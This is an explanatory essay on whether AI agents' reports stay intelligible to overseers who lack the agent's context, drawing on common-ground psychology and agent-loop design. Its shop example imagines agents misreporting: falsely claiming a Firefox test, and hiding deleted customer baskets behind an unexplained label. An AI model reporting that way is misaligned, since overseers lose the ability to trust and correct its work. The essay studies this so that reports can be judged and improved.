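# Whether AI agents' reports stay intelligible to overseers who lack the agent's working context

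## What an agent's report is and what its reader has not seen

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a search engine or a command line. When it stops, it writes a report to the person who set the task. Some researchers call this report a reply, a self-report or a summary. The overseer is whoever must judge the work or decide what happens next, usually the person who set the task but sometimes another model. A report is intelligible if the overseer can interpret it using only what they have seen, so a report can be unintelligible even if every statement in it is true.

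*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) prints a report of this kind by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. The requester, whose messages came from a script, wanted a small model of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long documents nearly as well as a large one. The agent was to survey the area first and suggest a few feasible directions. It made 41 tool calls before it replied: five searches of a paper index, ten calls to read papers, one to list files, one to read a file, 22 simulated studies, and two calls to write files, including its notes.

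The agent then reported, among other things, that passing "reader_size: 70B" had no effect. It reported +2.1 on science and −2.2 on legal text for HyDE, a retrieval technique, and described this as "exactly R07's stated failure mode on exact-match lookups". It also wrote that another result, which peaked at about 8k, replicates and refines R09.

Someone who works on document question answering can follow parts of this. The requester may know HyDE, a published technique in which a model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system then searches for passages that resemble the draft. If not, they can look it up. They cannot look up R07 or R09, which are only the identifiers under which the literature index returned papers to the agent. From the surrounding words they might guess that R07 is a paper whose authors admit to a weakness, but not which paper. The setting "reader_size: 70B" looks like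 an attempt to use a model with 70 billion parameters. If the attempt had no effect, the requester would have to write back to find out which model produced the numbers. The answer might matter a good deal, because they set out to improve a model a tenth of that size.

Each of these three expressions is an information gap, meaning the reader cannot interpret it using the report and what they had already seen. The agent did not invent R07 or R09, but an information gap is often a coined label, meaning a name, number or short form that the agent introduced during the work. Jiang and colleagues give "crn_hierbm25_L" as an example.

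### How the agent's context grows away from the reader's

An agent works in a cycle that developers call the agent loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains with a small example. The model receives a request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. It responds with text, a tool call, or both. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the output to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call, and that last response is the report. In the example, the agent is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and writes that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests now pass. Larger jobs take far more steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent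 could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

All of this text accumulates in the context window, which limits how much combined input and output a model can handle in one call. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Context windows have become very large. Anthropic lists 1 million tokens for its Fable models and for recent versions of its other models.

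The agent's working context is everything it has read or written during the task, including tool outputs, notes and memory files. The reader's context is only what the overseer has seen: their own messages, the files they supplied and the agent's earlier reports. Earlier reports count because once an agent has explained R07 to the requester, it can keep using the name.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the coding agent Claude Code, shows how far the agent's context and its reader's diverge even in a short job. The user asks the agent to fix a bug that gives people an error after their login renews. The table groups the items that enter the agent's context before it writes its summary, with illustrative token counts.

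| What enters the agent's context | Tokens | What appears in the user's terminal |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool names, skill descriptions, details of the computer | 5,050 | Nothing |
| The agent's notes from earlier sessions | 680 | Nothing |
| Standing instructions for the user and the project | 2,120 | Nothing, though the user or a colleague may have written them |
| The user's request | 45 | All of it |
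| Four source files and the results of one search | 7,500 | One line for each |
| Two sets of project rules that load with those files | 670 | One line for each |
| The agent's explanation of the bug and its two edits | 1,800 | All of it |
| Messages from a formatting program after each edit | 220 | Nothing |
| Output of the tests | 1,200 | A short notice and the number of passes |

That makes about 19,300 tokens, of which the terminal has shown about 1,850 in full. The agent then writes, "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." (These are login tokens, not units of text.) A user who was watching can understand "token rotation" because the agent explained the bug on screen shortly before, but a user who reads only the last message may not.

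Users leave newer agents to work alone for long periods. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model's autonomous runs can last for hours, and it can keep working toward a goal for several days. An agent that works this long needs notes. In the long-document task, the system prompt told the agent to keep a running file of what it had tried, what it had found and what remained, so that it could resume the work later. The agent's notes contain the expression "reader_size: 70B".

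Notes become memory when the software loads them into a later session. Claude Code, for instance, loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's main memory file at the start of a session, without showing any of it in the terminal. A name that the agent wrote down on Monday is therefore in its context on Thursday before the user types anything, though the user may never have seen it in either session.

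Long tasks can also fill the agent's context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the agent writes a summary to replace the older part of the conversation. According to Anthropic, the summary in Claude Code keeps the user's requests, the main technical concepts, the files involved with important snippets, the errors and their fixes, and the pending tasks, but omits full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. The software then re-reads up to five recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. The user sees a notice that compaction has happened, but not the summary. In Codex, the user could not read the whole replacement because, as Bolin explains, part of it is an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can convert into a form the model can use. A milder remedy, described in Anthropic's guidance for developers, is tool-result clearing,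 in which the software drops old results that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record that the call took place.

Both remedies can leave a name in the working context after the material that explained it is gone. An agent that writes "R07" late in a long task may no longer have the paper's text in its context, and might need to reopen the paper to say what R07 is.

Some agents also delegate parts of a task to subagents. Each subagent starts with its own fresh context, and only its final response comes back to the main agent. In the simulated session, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main agent then writes its own account for the user, so two reports separate the user from the files.

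### Why the report is often all the overseer reads

Scalable oversight studies how a weaker or less informed overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI. It becomes necessary when people can no longer check the work by redoing it or following every step. An overseer who reads an agent's report is in this position even if they know the field better than the agent does, because they know much less about what happened during the task.

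In principle the overseer could read the record. In the long-document task, that would mean going through the papers the agent opened and the 22 studies it ran, which is most of the work the requester delegated. People delegate to save that time, and developers encourage them to delegate. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* compares the model to a highly capable colleague. The user explains the situation, agrees with the colleague on what a strong final result looks like, and leaves the colleague to work, sometimes for days.

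An agent could keep its overseer informed by sending messages as it works, but it may not write many. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that the company's latest models might skip summaries after tool calls, and that Claude Fable 5.1 tends to write few progress updates during long stretches of work unless the user asks for them.

The overseer usually has the product of the work as well as the report. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, which the user can run or read. Still, someone has to decide which changes to check closely, and the report is the natural place to start. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, name two things a user needs to learn once an agent has finished: whether it achieved the goal, and whether it caused side effects or other changes to its environment.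 In their example, an agent trying to fix a bug in a software project might overlook a requirement that the fix work with older versions, leave the tests out of date, introduce a security hole, or remove an unrelated function. A user who reads only that the agent fixed the bug would not know about any of these problems.

### Four properties of a report

An agent's report can serve its overseer badly in several ways, and the research on such reports is confusing unless these are distinguished. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the site logs customers out at checkout, and to fix it. Each report in the table lacks only one of four properties.

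| Property | What one judges it against | A report that lacks only this property |
|---|---|---|
| The task succeeded | The website afterwards | "The site still logs out customers who pay by card. I tried two fixes, neither worked, and I undid both." |
| The report is faithful | The record of the work | The fix works, and the agent explains it clearly and in full, but adds that it also tested the site in Firefox, which it never opened. |
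| The report is complete | The record of the work, and what the owner needs to know | The fix works, and every sentence is true and clear, but the agent does not mention that it deleted the customers' saved baskets. |
| The report is intelligible | What the owner has seen | "Cause was F2. Applied B-long from the notes. S1 to S4 pass, K wiped." In the agent's notes, K stands for the customers' saved baskets. |

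Task success is a property of the work rather than the report. The table includes it because readers can easily mistake the quality of a report for the quality of the work.

In both of the last two rows, the agent has deleted the saved baskets and the owner does not know it. But a checker who compares each report with the record will object only to the first. The second report accurately discloses the deletion, but under a name that means nothing to the owner. To catch that failure, the checker has to ask what the owner has seen. The claim about Firefox is false whoever reads it, but whether a report is intelligible depends on the reader. A developer who had read the agent's notes would find the second report clear.

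Intelligibility in this sense is also narrower than what Jiang and colleagues call a reply's usability, which further requires the agent to write in the requester's language and answer the request.

A report can be unintelligible to its reader without having anything else wrong with it. R07 may well describe exactly the weakness that the agent attributes to it. But the requester cannot check this until they know which paper "R07" refers to, so they also cannot judge whether the report is faithful.

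### The report and the agent's reasoning

An agent built on a current model also writes out reasoning before and between its tool calls, where it plans, tries out explanations and works through results. Developers often call this text thinking. The agent uses it for its own next step and doesn't need to write it for an outside reader. In a sample instruction for developers, Anthropic accepts terse shorthand between tool calls as the model thinking out loud, but asks the model to write differently at the end, for a reader who "didn't see any of that". The instruction continues: "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs". Anthropic recommends this instruction because, after many tool calls, Claude Fable 5 can write to the user in chains of arrows or refer to thinking that the user never saw.

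The overseer normally has little access to the agent's reasoning. Claude Fable 5 returns only a summary of its thinking, and Codex passes the reasoning back to the model encrypted, with a short readable summary alongside. Whether overseers can monitor an agent by its reasoning is a separate research question. Answering it would not settle whether the reports are intelligible, because an agent could reason in private shorthand and then write a clear report, or reason in plain English and then send the shop owner a message about K that the owner can't understand.

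## Theory of common ground and of writing for an audience

The shop owner cannot tell what K means because the agent has relied on something that only the agent knows. Since the 1960s, philosophers and psychologists have studied how people avoid this problem in conversation. A speaker can safely rely on the common ground, which is whatever the speaker and listener both know, and know that they both know. In Jiang and colleagues' definition, an information gap presupposes common ground that the requester lacks.

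### What a speaker may take for granted

To presuppose something is to treat it as background that everyone in the conversation shares. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Alice asserts that she has an errand, but she presupposes that she has a sister. According to Stalnaker, the common ground in the simplest conversations is what everyone believes and recognises that everyone believes, and a speaker presupposes whatever she takes to be part of it. She can be mistaken and presuppose something her listener has never heard of.

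This is often harmless. If Bob did not know that Alice has a sister, he will conclude that she does and carry on. The philosopher David Lewis called this adjustment accommodation. The requester in the long-document task can likewise accept that something called R07 exists. But unlike Bob, who only has to accept that the sister exists, the requester also needs to know which paper R07 is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* explains that when listeners accept an assertion, its content joins the common ground and later sentences can presuppose it. A reader who could not interpret the sentence about R07 has little to add to the common ground, and so may not understand later sentences that build on it either.

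Lewis in 1969 and Stephen Schiffer in 1972 both concluded that for two people, Ann and Bob, to share knowledge of a fact, both must know it, each must know that the other knows it, each must know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Lewis called this common knowledge, and Schiffer called it mutual knowledge.

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, show why a few steps of one person knowing what the other knows are not enough. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann sees the correction and later asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If Bob has read only the early edition, he will think she means *A Day at the Races*. Now suppose Bob has seen the correction and circled it, and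 Ann has noticed his circle without his knowing. Both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob may still think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she has read only the early edition. Clark and Marshall can construct a similar failure for any finite number of steps.

Yet people choose phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy" within seconds. Drawing on Lewis and Schiffer, Clark and Marshall propose that people look for one piece of evidence that supports all the steps at once. Suppose Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Instead of working through the steps one by one, Ann only has to assume that Bob is paying attention when she is and is rational enough to draw the same conclusions.

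The failures in agents' reports are usually simpler than the one in the newspaper story. When an agent refers to "R07", the requester doesn't know which paper that is. Ann would have had to check first whether Bob knew what she was referring to, and the agent's reference fails at that step. The candle example is more useful here because it leads to the question of what evidence an agent could have that its reader knows a name.

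### Evidence that the reader knows a name

Clark and Marshall trace such evidence to three main sources, which people often combine.

| Source of evidence | Example between two people | What an agent and its overseer share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a community | Two psychiatrists can mention Freud's theory of neurosis without explaining it | Ordinary language, and terms such as HyDE if the overseer works in the field |
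| Shared surroundings | Ann and Bob can both see the candle | Files that the overseer supplied, and whatever the software shows on their screen |
| Shared conversation | Ann says that she bought a candle, and can then say "the candle" | The overseer's messages and the agent's earlier reports |

Community membership is the source of common ground that an agent can use most freely, though it has to guess the overseer's communities from a few messages and files. Shared membership also lets the agent refer to things that nobody has mentioned yet. Ann can say that she bought a candle but the wick had broken off, because everyone knows that candles have wicks. An agent repairing a program can likewise refer to "the tests" if its overseer knows that software projects usually have some, but that knowledge wouldn't help the overseer understand "S1 to S4".

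The name "R07" fails on every row because no research community uses it for the paper, and it appears in neither the requester's files nor any message the requester had seen.

People need to remember who was present when they learned something, as well as what they learned. Clark and Marshall compare this kind of memory to a diary. In their example, Ann has just told Bob at a party about her theory of the Marx brothers' success in Hollywood. When she turns to her cousin Charles, the theory is still fresh in her mind, but she has to explain it from the beginning. An agent reporting to its overseer after a long task is in much the same position. Its context normally distinguishes the overseer's messages from tool outputs, so it could in principle work out what the overseer has seen. Notes and compaction summaries can lose this distinction. For example, a line that mentions an identifier such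 as R07 may not record whether the overseer has heard of it.

A report can also refer to something the reader has not yet seen but could find. Ann can say "this candle" before Bob has noticed it, as long as he only has to look to see it. The path of a file in the overseer's own folder works similarly, although opening the file and finding the right passage takes longer than glancing at a table. The path doesn't help if the file is on a machine the overseer cannot access.

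Adding words doesn't always help. Clark and Marshall imagine Ann telling Bob that a doctor introduced her to a lawyer, "and she gave me some advice". If Bob asks who gave the advice, Ann can answer that it was the lawyer. Answering that it was the woman in black wouldn't help, because Ann hasn't told Bob what anyone wore. An agent that explained R07 as "the paper from my second search" would make the same mistake.

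### Choosing words for a particular reader

Speakers fit their words to what their particular listeners know. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) calls this audience design. Listeners assume that the speaker had good reason to expect them to work out the meaning from the common ground, and they use this assumption to choose between interpretations.

Clark and Murphy illustrate this with a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. A researcher showed it to students and asked some of them, "You know who this man is, don't you?" They answered that it was Reagan. The researcher asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?" Only two of 20 thought the question was about Reagan. "This man" fitted both men equally well in both questions, so the students picked the one the researcher seemed to expect them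 to know, or not to know.

Newly coined expressions depend even more on this reasoning. A listener can understand "My sister managed to Houdini her way into her office" by thinking of what Houdini was famous for. But people could not interpret "do a Nancy King to the salad", because Clark had made Nancy King up. When they first read a story in which she did something that fit the phrase, they interpreted it as he had predicted. Clark and Murphy point out that such coinages have no fixed list of possible meanings for a listener to choose from. An agent's coined labels pose a similar problem, and often a worse one, because a single letter gives the reader fewer clues than a verb made from a name.

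Trusting the writer can then mislead the reader. A shop owner who assumes that the agent chose its words for them might take "Cause was F2" to mean the F2 key on a keyboard, and so see no reason to ask. Readers also draw conclusions from how specific a name is. According to Clark and Murphy, someone who says "the desk chair" suggests that there are other chairs to distinguish it from. "B-long" similarly suggests that there is another B, and the owner may wonder what happened to it.

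### What a one-way report loses

In conversation, speakers do not have to get all this right the first time. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution into two phases. The speaker presents some words, and the listener accepts them by giving evidence of having understood. This process, which they call grounding, is complete when both people believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

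In one recorded conversation, a man called Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had uttered a question but had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood him. Listeners show understanding by nodding or saying "uh huh", by replying in a way that fits what came before, or simply by continuing to pay attention. Speakers who are unsure of a name can check it mid-sentence. Another speaker in the recordings says "a man called Annegra" in a questioning tone, and the listener supplies the right name, Allegra, before the speaker goes on.

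What people can do cheaply depends on the medium.

| | Face-to-face conversation | Letters and e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing surroundings, seeing and hearing each other | Yes | No |
| Showing understanding while the other person is still speaking | Yes | No |
| Revising the words in private first | No | Yes |
| Going back over the words later | No | Yes |
| Pausing to plan | Costly, since a long gap can mislead | Free |
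| Having the other person correct a misunderstanding | Cheap | Costly |

Clark and Brennan predict that people who write letters or e-mails will try hard not to rely on their readers to correct misunderstandings, and will revise before sending instead. An agent's report is like an e-mail in that the agent can revise it before sending it but gets no sign when the reader stops following. On this theory, an agent should take more care over how it refers to things in a report than a speaker would in conversation.

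The comparison misses that an overseer who is still at the keyboard can ask "What is R07?" and may have the answer within seconds. That is a fair reason not to demand that every report explain everything. Clark and Brennan hold that people in conversation try to minimise their joint work, and it sometimes takes less joint work to offer a short name and wait for a question. The overseer's purpose also matters, since someone who only wants to know whether the tests passed doesn't need to learn the name of each run.

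But asking the agent works only if the reader notices the gap and the agent can still fill it. The owner who thinks F2 is a key will not ask, and compaction may have removed the information the agent needs to answer from its context. An overseer who reads the report the next morning, or who supervises several agents, has to delay a decision or make one without understanding the report.

### How names become short

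People who keep talking about the same things soon find short names for them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured this with eight pairs of students separated by an opaque screen. Both students in a pair had the same 12 figures, which looked a little like people or animals but had no established names. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and each pair did the task six times, with a new order each time.

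Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, then as "the person ice skating that has two arms" in the second round, and as "the ice skater" by the fourth. The pairs misplaced only about 2% of the figures.

The matchers helped make these names. One matcher, who could not follow a long description of a person carrying something, asked whether the director meant "the guy that's pointing to the left again". The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their names for a figure only if their listeners could reply.

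According to Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark's 1996 account, as Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) summarise it, two people who settle on such a name form a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. Only those two people share the pact, because only they took part in the conversation that produced it. A newcomer who heard "the ice skater" would have to guess which figure it meant. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) make the general point that speakers choose their wording based on the common ground they have built up with that partner so far.

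Psychologists disagree about how closely such names are tied to a partner. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, distinguish pacts from a simpler explanation, that people reuse a name merely because they already associate it with the object. Brennan and Hanna (2009), in *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue*, review another dispute, over how early in processing people take account of a partner's knowledge. Neither dispute matters much to an agent's overseer, because someone who has never seen the name crn_hierbm25_L has no agreement about it and no earlier use to remember.

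An agent that names its own runs shortens its descriptions in a similar way, but without a partner. It may first describe an experiment's settings in full, then save the results under a short name and use that name in its notes and commands. The name works every time because the software returns the right file. No one asks "which run?", the question that would show a human speaker that a name had become too short.

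The comparison with human pairs is only partial, because Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers needed a listener's replies before they shortened the names they used, and the agent has no such listener. Its labels are probably closer to the abbreviations in private notes, which can be as short as the writer likes because the writer is also the reader. These labels become a problem when the agent uses them in a report.

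### A model of the choice between a label and a description

Cognitive scientists express this choice mathematically in the rational speech act model. The speaker wants to convey a meaning s, here the identity of a paper, and compares possible utterances u. Each utterance gets a score:

**score(u) = ln L(s | u, context) − c × length(u)**

L is the chance that a listener who has this context will understand the utterance correctly. Its natural logarithm, ln, is 0 when the listener is certain to succeed and becomes more negative as L falls. The constant c is the penalty for each token. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker picks the utterance with the highest score.

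Suppose an agent can refer to a paper by the label "R07", which takes 2 tokens, or by a description, which takes 12. In the agent's context, both identify the paper with certainty. In the reader's context, the description still does, but the label could refer to any of ten equally likely papers. The penalty c is 0.1 per token.

| | Label, 2 tokens | Description, 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the agent's context | 1 | 1 |
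| Score in the agent's context | 0 − 0.2 = **−0.2** | 0 − 1.2 = **−1.2** |
| Chance of success in the reader's context | 0.1 | 1 |
| Score in the reader's context | −2.3 − 0.2 = **−2.5** | 0 − 1.2 = **−1.2** |

An agent writes the description if it uses the reader's context to predict what the reader will understand. If it uses its own context, it writes the label, even though its formula rewards being understood, because the reader it imagines already knows what the label means.

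A high penalty on length has the same result for another reason. The label saves 10 tokens but reduces the reader's understanding by 2.3, so it scores higher whenever 10c is greater than 2.3, or c is above about 0.23. Above that threshold, even a writer who knows exactly what the reader has seen will write "R07". With a hundred possible papers instead of ten, the threshold would double to about 0.46, because the reader would be less likely to guess the right one.

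In the fuller model, speakers choose each utterance with a probability proportional to e raised to its score times a multiplier, which is larger for more consistent speakers. With a multiplier of 1 and c at 0.1, a writer who uses the agent's context chooses the label about 73% of the time, and a writer who uses the reader's context chooses it about 21% of the time. An occasional unexplained label is therefore weak evidence that an agent has misjudged its reader.

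Suppose a report mentions the same paper five times, and the reader needs to identify it only once to follow every mention. With c at 0.1, using the bare label each time takes 10 tokens and scores −3.3, while using the full description each time takes 60 tokens and scores −6.0. Giving the label with its description at the first mention and the label alone after that takes 22 tokens and scores −2.2, the best of the three. A coined label can therefore work well, provided the agent first explains to the reader what it refers to.

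### Predictions for agents' reports

If agents write from their own contexts, information gaps should become more common as agents do more work that the reader has not seen. Gaps should be rarer for names the agent explained in an earlier report. Established technical terms should confuse only readers from outside the field, while labels from the agent's notes should confuse almost everyone.

Jiang and colleagues traced each coined label that the reader could not interpret to its first occurrence in the agent's context. Of these labels, 53% first appeared in a file that the agent had written, in project memory from an earlier session, or in the arguments of some other tool call. The agents may have named things for themselves and then kept using the names, but the result fits equally well with agents that knew what the reader had seen and preferred to be brief.

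One way to separate the two is to tell the agent what the reader has seen, which should help if the agent has only been using the wrong context. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, such a notice left the share of failed replies almost unchanged, at 50% compared with 52%. Adding explicit requirements for the reply, including a definition of every name the user had not seen, lowered the share to 43%. A lack of information about the reader therefore does not fully explain the failures. The agents may have had the information and not used it when choosing their words, or they may have strongly favored short replies, and the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

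The theory cannot do so by itself either. It describes people, who form beliefs about one another, and a language model need not calculate anything like L when it writes. The formula also does not supply a value of c for any real agent. Because both the context and c are free to vary, one can explain almost any single label after the fact. A proper test would vary what the reader has seen and the pressure to be brief one at a time, holding the other fixed.

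## Experiments on speakers who know more than their listeners

Psychologists have long run experiments that give a speaker information the listener lacks and measure how well the speaker allows for the difference. People usually allow for some of it but not enough, even when they know what the listener is missing. More recently, researchers have given language models similar tasks. The models make some of the same mistakes and some that people rarely make.

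### Guessing what less informed people think

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know or will understand. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) introduced the term, which Robin Hogarth had suggested, in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. Economists usually assumed that a well-informed buyer or seller could work out what a less informed one would think, and the three researchers wanted to know whether this was true when money was at stake.

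They first gave 51 business students a financial report on each of eight real companies, with figures up to 1979, and asked them to predict the earnings per share for 1980. Other students then read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. Their job was to estimate the first group's average prediction, so they had to set aside the number they had just read. Camerer and colleagues measured how far they failed to do so:

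**w = (estimate of the first group's prediction − first group's prediction) / (actual earnings − first group's prediction)**

Suppose the first group predicted $2.00 and the company earned $3.00. A student who estimates the first group's prediction at $2.00 has a bias, w, of 0. An estimate of $2.50 gives a bias of 0.5, and $3.00 gives 1.

Thirty-two students who had seen the 1980 earnings worked alone to estimate the first group's predictions, and earned a dollar for each estimate within 10% of the right answer. Their estimates leaned toward the actual earnings. The 13 who learned the right answer after each guess did no better than the other 19. The task itself was not confusing, since students who had not seen the 1980 earnings could guess the first group's predictions without consistent error.

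A market helped more. Two groups of nine students traded an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction, so anyone who priced it by the actual earnings stood to lose money. These traders showed about half as much bias as the students who worked alone, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues suggest that the less biased traders influenced the others, because they tended to know they were less biased and made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers. An agent's report rarely gets this kind of correction, because one agent writes it and the overseer has no competing report to compare it with.

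Even a moderately biased writer can leave a label unexplained. In the earlier example, "R07" identifies a paper with probability 1 in the agent's context and 0.1 in the reader's. If the same index applies to the chance of being understood, a writer with bias w expects the label to be understood with probability 0.1 + 0.9w. At a penalty of 0.1 per token, the label scores higher than the description whenever w is above about 0.3. A writer can therefore allow for more than half of the difference between the two contexts and still write "R07".

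### Overestimating how well one is understood

In her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton studied a task that resembles writing a message more closely than estimating a forecast does. She asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song while a listener tried to name it, and to predict how often listeners would succeed. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, but the listeners heard only the taps.

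Arbitrary meanings can also seem obvious to people who have learned them. In 1995 Boaz Keysar and Bridget Bly taught some people that the old English idiom "the goose hangs high" meant the future looked good, and taught others that it meant the future looked gloomy. Each group thought that someone who had never heard the idiom would be more likely to guess the meaning that group had learned. But a newcomer could not have worked out the meaning from the words, just as a newcomer could not work out from the letter K that it stands for a shop's saved baskets.

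Keysar and Anne Henly went on to compare speakers' guesses with what listeners actually understood. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers read out ambiguous sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", trying to convey one of the two meanings. They knew that the sentences were ambiguous but relied on their intonation. Listeners understood 61% of the sentences. When a listener misunderstood, the speaker thought they had understood 46% of the time. When a listener did understand, the speaker thought they had not in only 12% of cases. Together these figures mean that speakers believed they had succeeded about 72% of the time, and that about a quarter of those apparent successes were failures. (The share was nearly half according to Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University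 of Chicago news article, but the other figures rule that out.)

Justin Kruger and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone in e-mail, where readers can't hear intonation. In one, students sent each other statements on everyday topics, half sarcastic and half serious, and the recipients had to tell which was which.

| Study | What the speaker tried to convey | Success that speakers expected | Actual success |
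|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | The name of a song, by tapping | 50% | 2.5% |
| Keysar and Henly | One of two meanings, by reading aloud | 72% | 61% |
| Kruger and colleagues | Sarcasm or seriousness, by e-mail | 78% | 56% |

The e-mail recipients could have got half of their answers right by guessing, so the messages had conveyed very little of the tone. Kruger and colleagues argue that senders "hear" the tone as they write and find it hard to imagine the message without it. To test this, they asked some senders to first read their statements aloud in the wrong tone, such as a sarcastic line in a serious voice, and these senders were less overconfident.

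In their second experiment, Keysar and Henly played recordings of the speakers to observers who also knew the intended meanings. The observers did not systematically overestimate how much the listeners had understood. If knowing the intended meaning were the whole problem, they should have made the same mistake as the speakers. According to Schonwlad, Keysar's explanation is that the mental effort of speaking makes it hard for people to notice that their words are difficult to understand. A second person who knows as much as the writer may therefore judge a draft better than the writer does. These experiments cannot show whether a second model could do the same for an agent's draft report.

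Listeners don't reliably notice when they have misunderstood, either. In Keysar and Henly's study, they were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. In *The extreme illusion of understanding* (Lau, Geipel and colleagues, 2022), Mandarin speakers spoke Chinese to Americans who knew none, and both groups overestimated how much the Americans understood. Partial understanding makes this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intentions more when the speaker used Spanish than when the speaker used a Chinese dialect. Mandarin speakers, whose language is close to that dialect, overestimated more with the dialect than with Spanish. A report that mixes ordinary English with a few private labels is probably partly understandable in the same way, so the overseer may wrongly feel that they have followed it.

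Some well-known effects in this field have turned out smaller than first reported. In a 2007 study, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom used a story about a girl, Vicki, whose sister moves her violin while she is away. Adults who knew where the violin had gone were more likely to expect Vicki to look there first. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the study in seven large experiments in 2014. The result did not replicate reliably, and they estimated the true effect at less than half the original size. Participants in the violin study predicted where someone would look, so its weakness doesn't undermine the findings on messages, but it is a reason to doubt that the bias is equally strong in every task.

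### Listeners who share some of the names

An overseer who has worked with an agent for weeks knows some of the names it uses, which should make the parts of its reports that use those names easier to follow. Shali Wu and Keysar (2007) found that sharing names also has a drawback. In their experiment, directors memorised names for unfamiliar shapes and then had to identify shapes to a partner. The directors knew whether their partner had learned most of the names or only a few.

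Directors whose partners knew most of the names used names more often, even for shapes whose names only the director knew. Directors with less informed partners tended to describe those shapes instead. Live Science's *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication* reports that the partners who shared more knowledge were twice as likely to ask for clarification. Sharing more knowledge can thus help a pair overall and still cause confusion about what they do not share. If agents behave like these directors, an overseer in a long collaboration would learn the names the agent explains, but the agent would become less careful with new ones.

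Personal closeness may have a similar effect, but the evidence conflicts. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) found that people who tried to convey a particular meaning with an ambiguous phrase overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. But in one of Kruger and colleagues' e-mail experiments, senders were as overconfident with strangers as with friends. An agent and its overseer are not friends in the relevant sense, so Wu and Keysar's result, which comes from varying how many names the pair shared, is more useful here.

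Readers who join late have the opposite problem, because they share almost none of the names. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark studied late joiners in 1989 with a card-matching task like the one in which students described a figure as an ice skater. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Partners who could take part in the conversation matched the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers who heard every word but could not speak matched about 80% in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started in the third round had missed the pair working out its names, and they matched only 68% to 73%, even though they could pause the recording. An overseer who reads only the final report has also missed the work in which the agent settled on its names, and the report may contain far fewer words than a recording.

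### When people take account of the listener

Wu and Keysar's directors knew which kind of partner they had and still used names that the partner did not know. Psychologists disagree about why people fail to apply such knowledge. One group, led by Keysar, holds that speakers plan from their own point of view, then check the result against what the listener knows and adjust it if they can. Another group, which includes Susan Brennan, Joy Hanna and Michael Tanenhaus, holds that common ground influences language from the start, as one of several competing constraints.

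In a 1996 experiment by William Horton and Keysar, speakers described a moving figure on a screen to a listener. The speaker's screen also showed a similar figure of a different size or shade. In half of the cases the listener could see this second figure too, so "the small circle" would make sense by comparison with a larger one. In the other half only the speaker could see it, and the listener would learn little from "small".

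In Horton and Keysar's experiment, speakers who could take their time compared the two figures more often when the listener could see both. Speakers who had to start quickly made the comparison about equally often in either case. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers start from what they see themselves, and that time pressure keeps them from then adjusting for the listener. Hansen, Spada and Schneider (2007) cite the study as evidence that time pressure affects people's control over communication. Someone who thinks speakers consider the listener's view from the start could reply that recalling what the listener can see also takes time, so that view might still have little influence on a hurried sentence.

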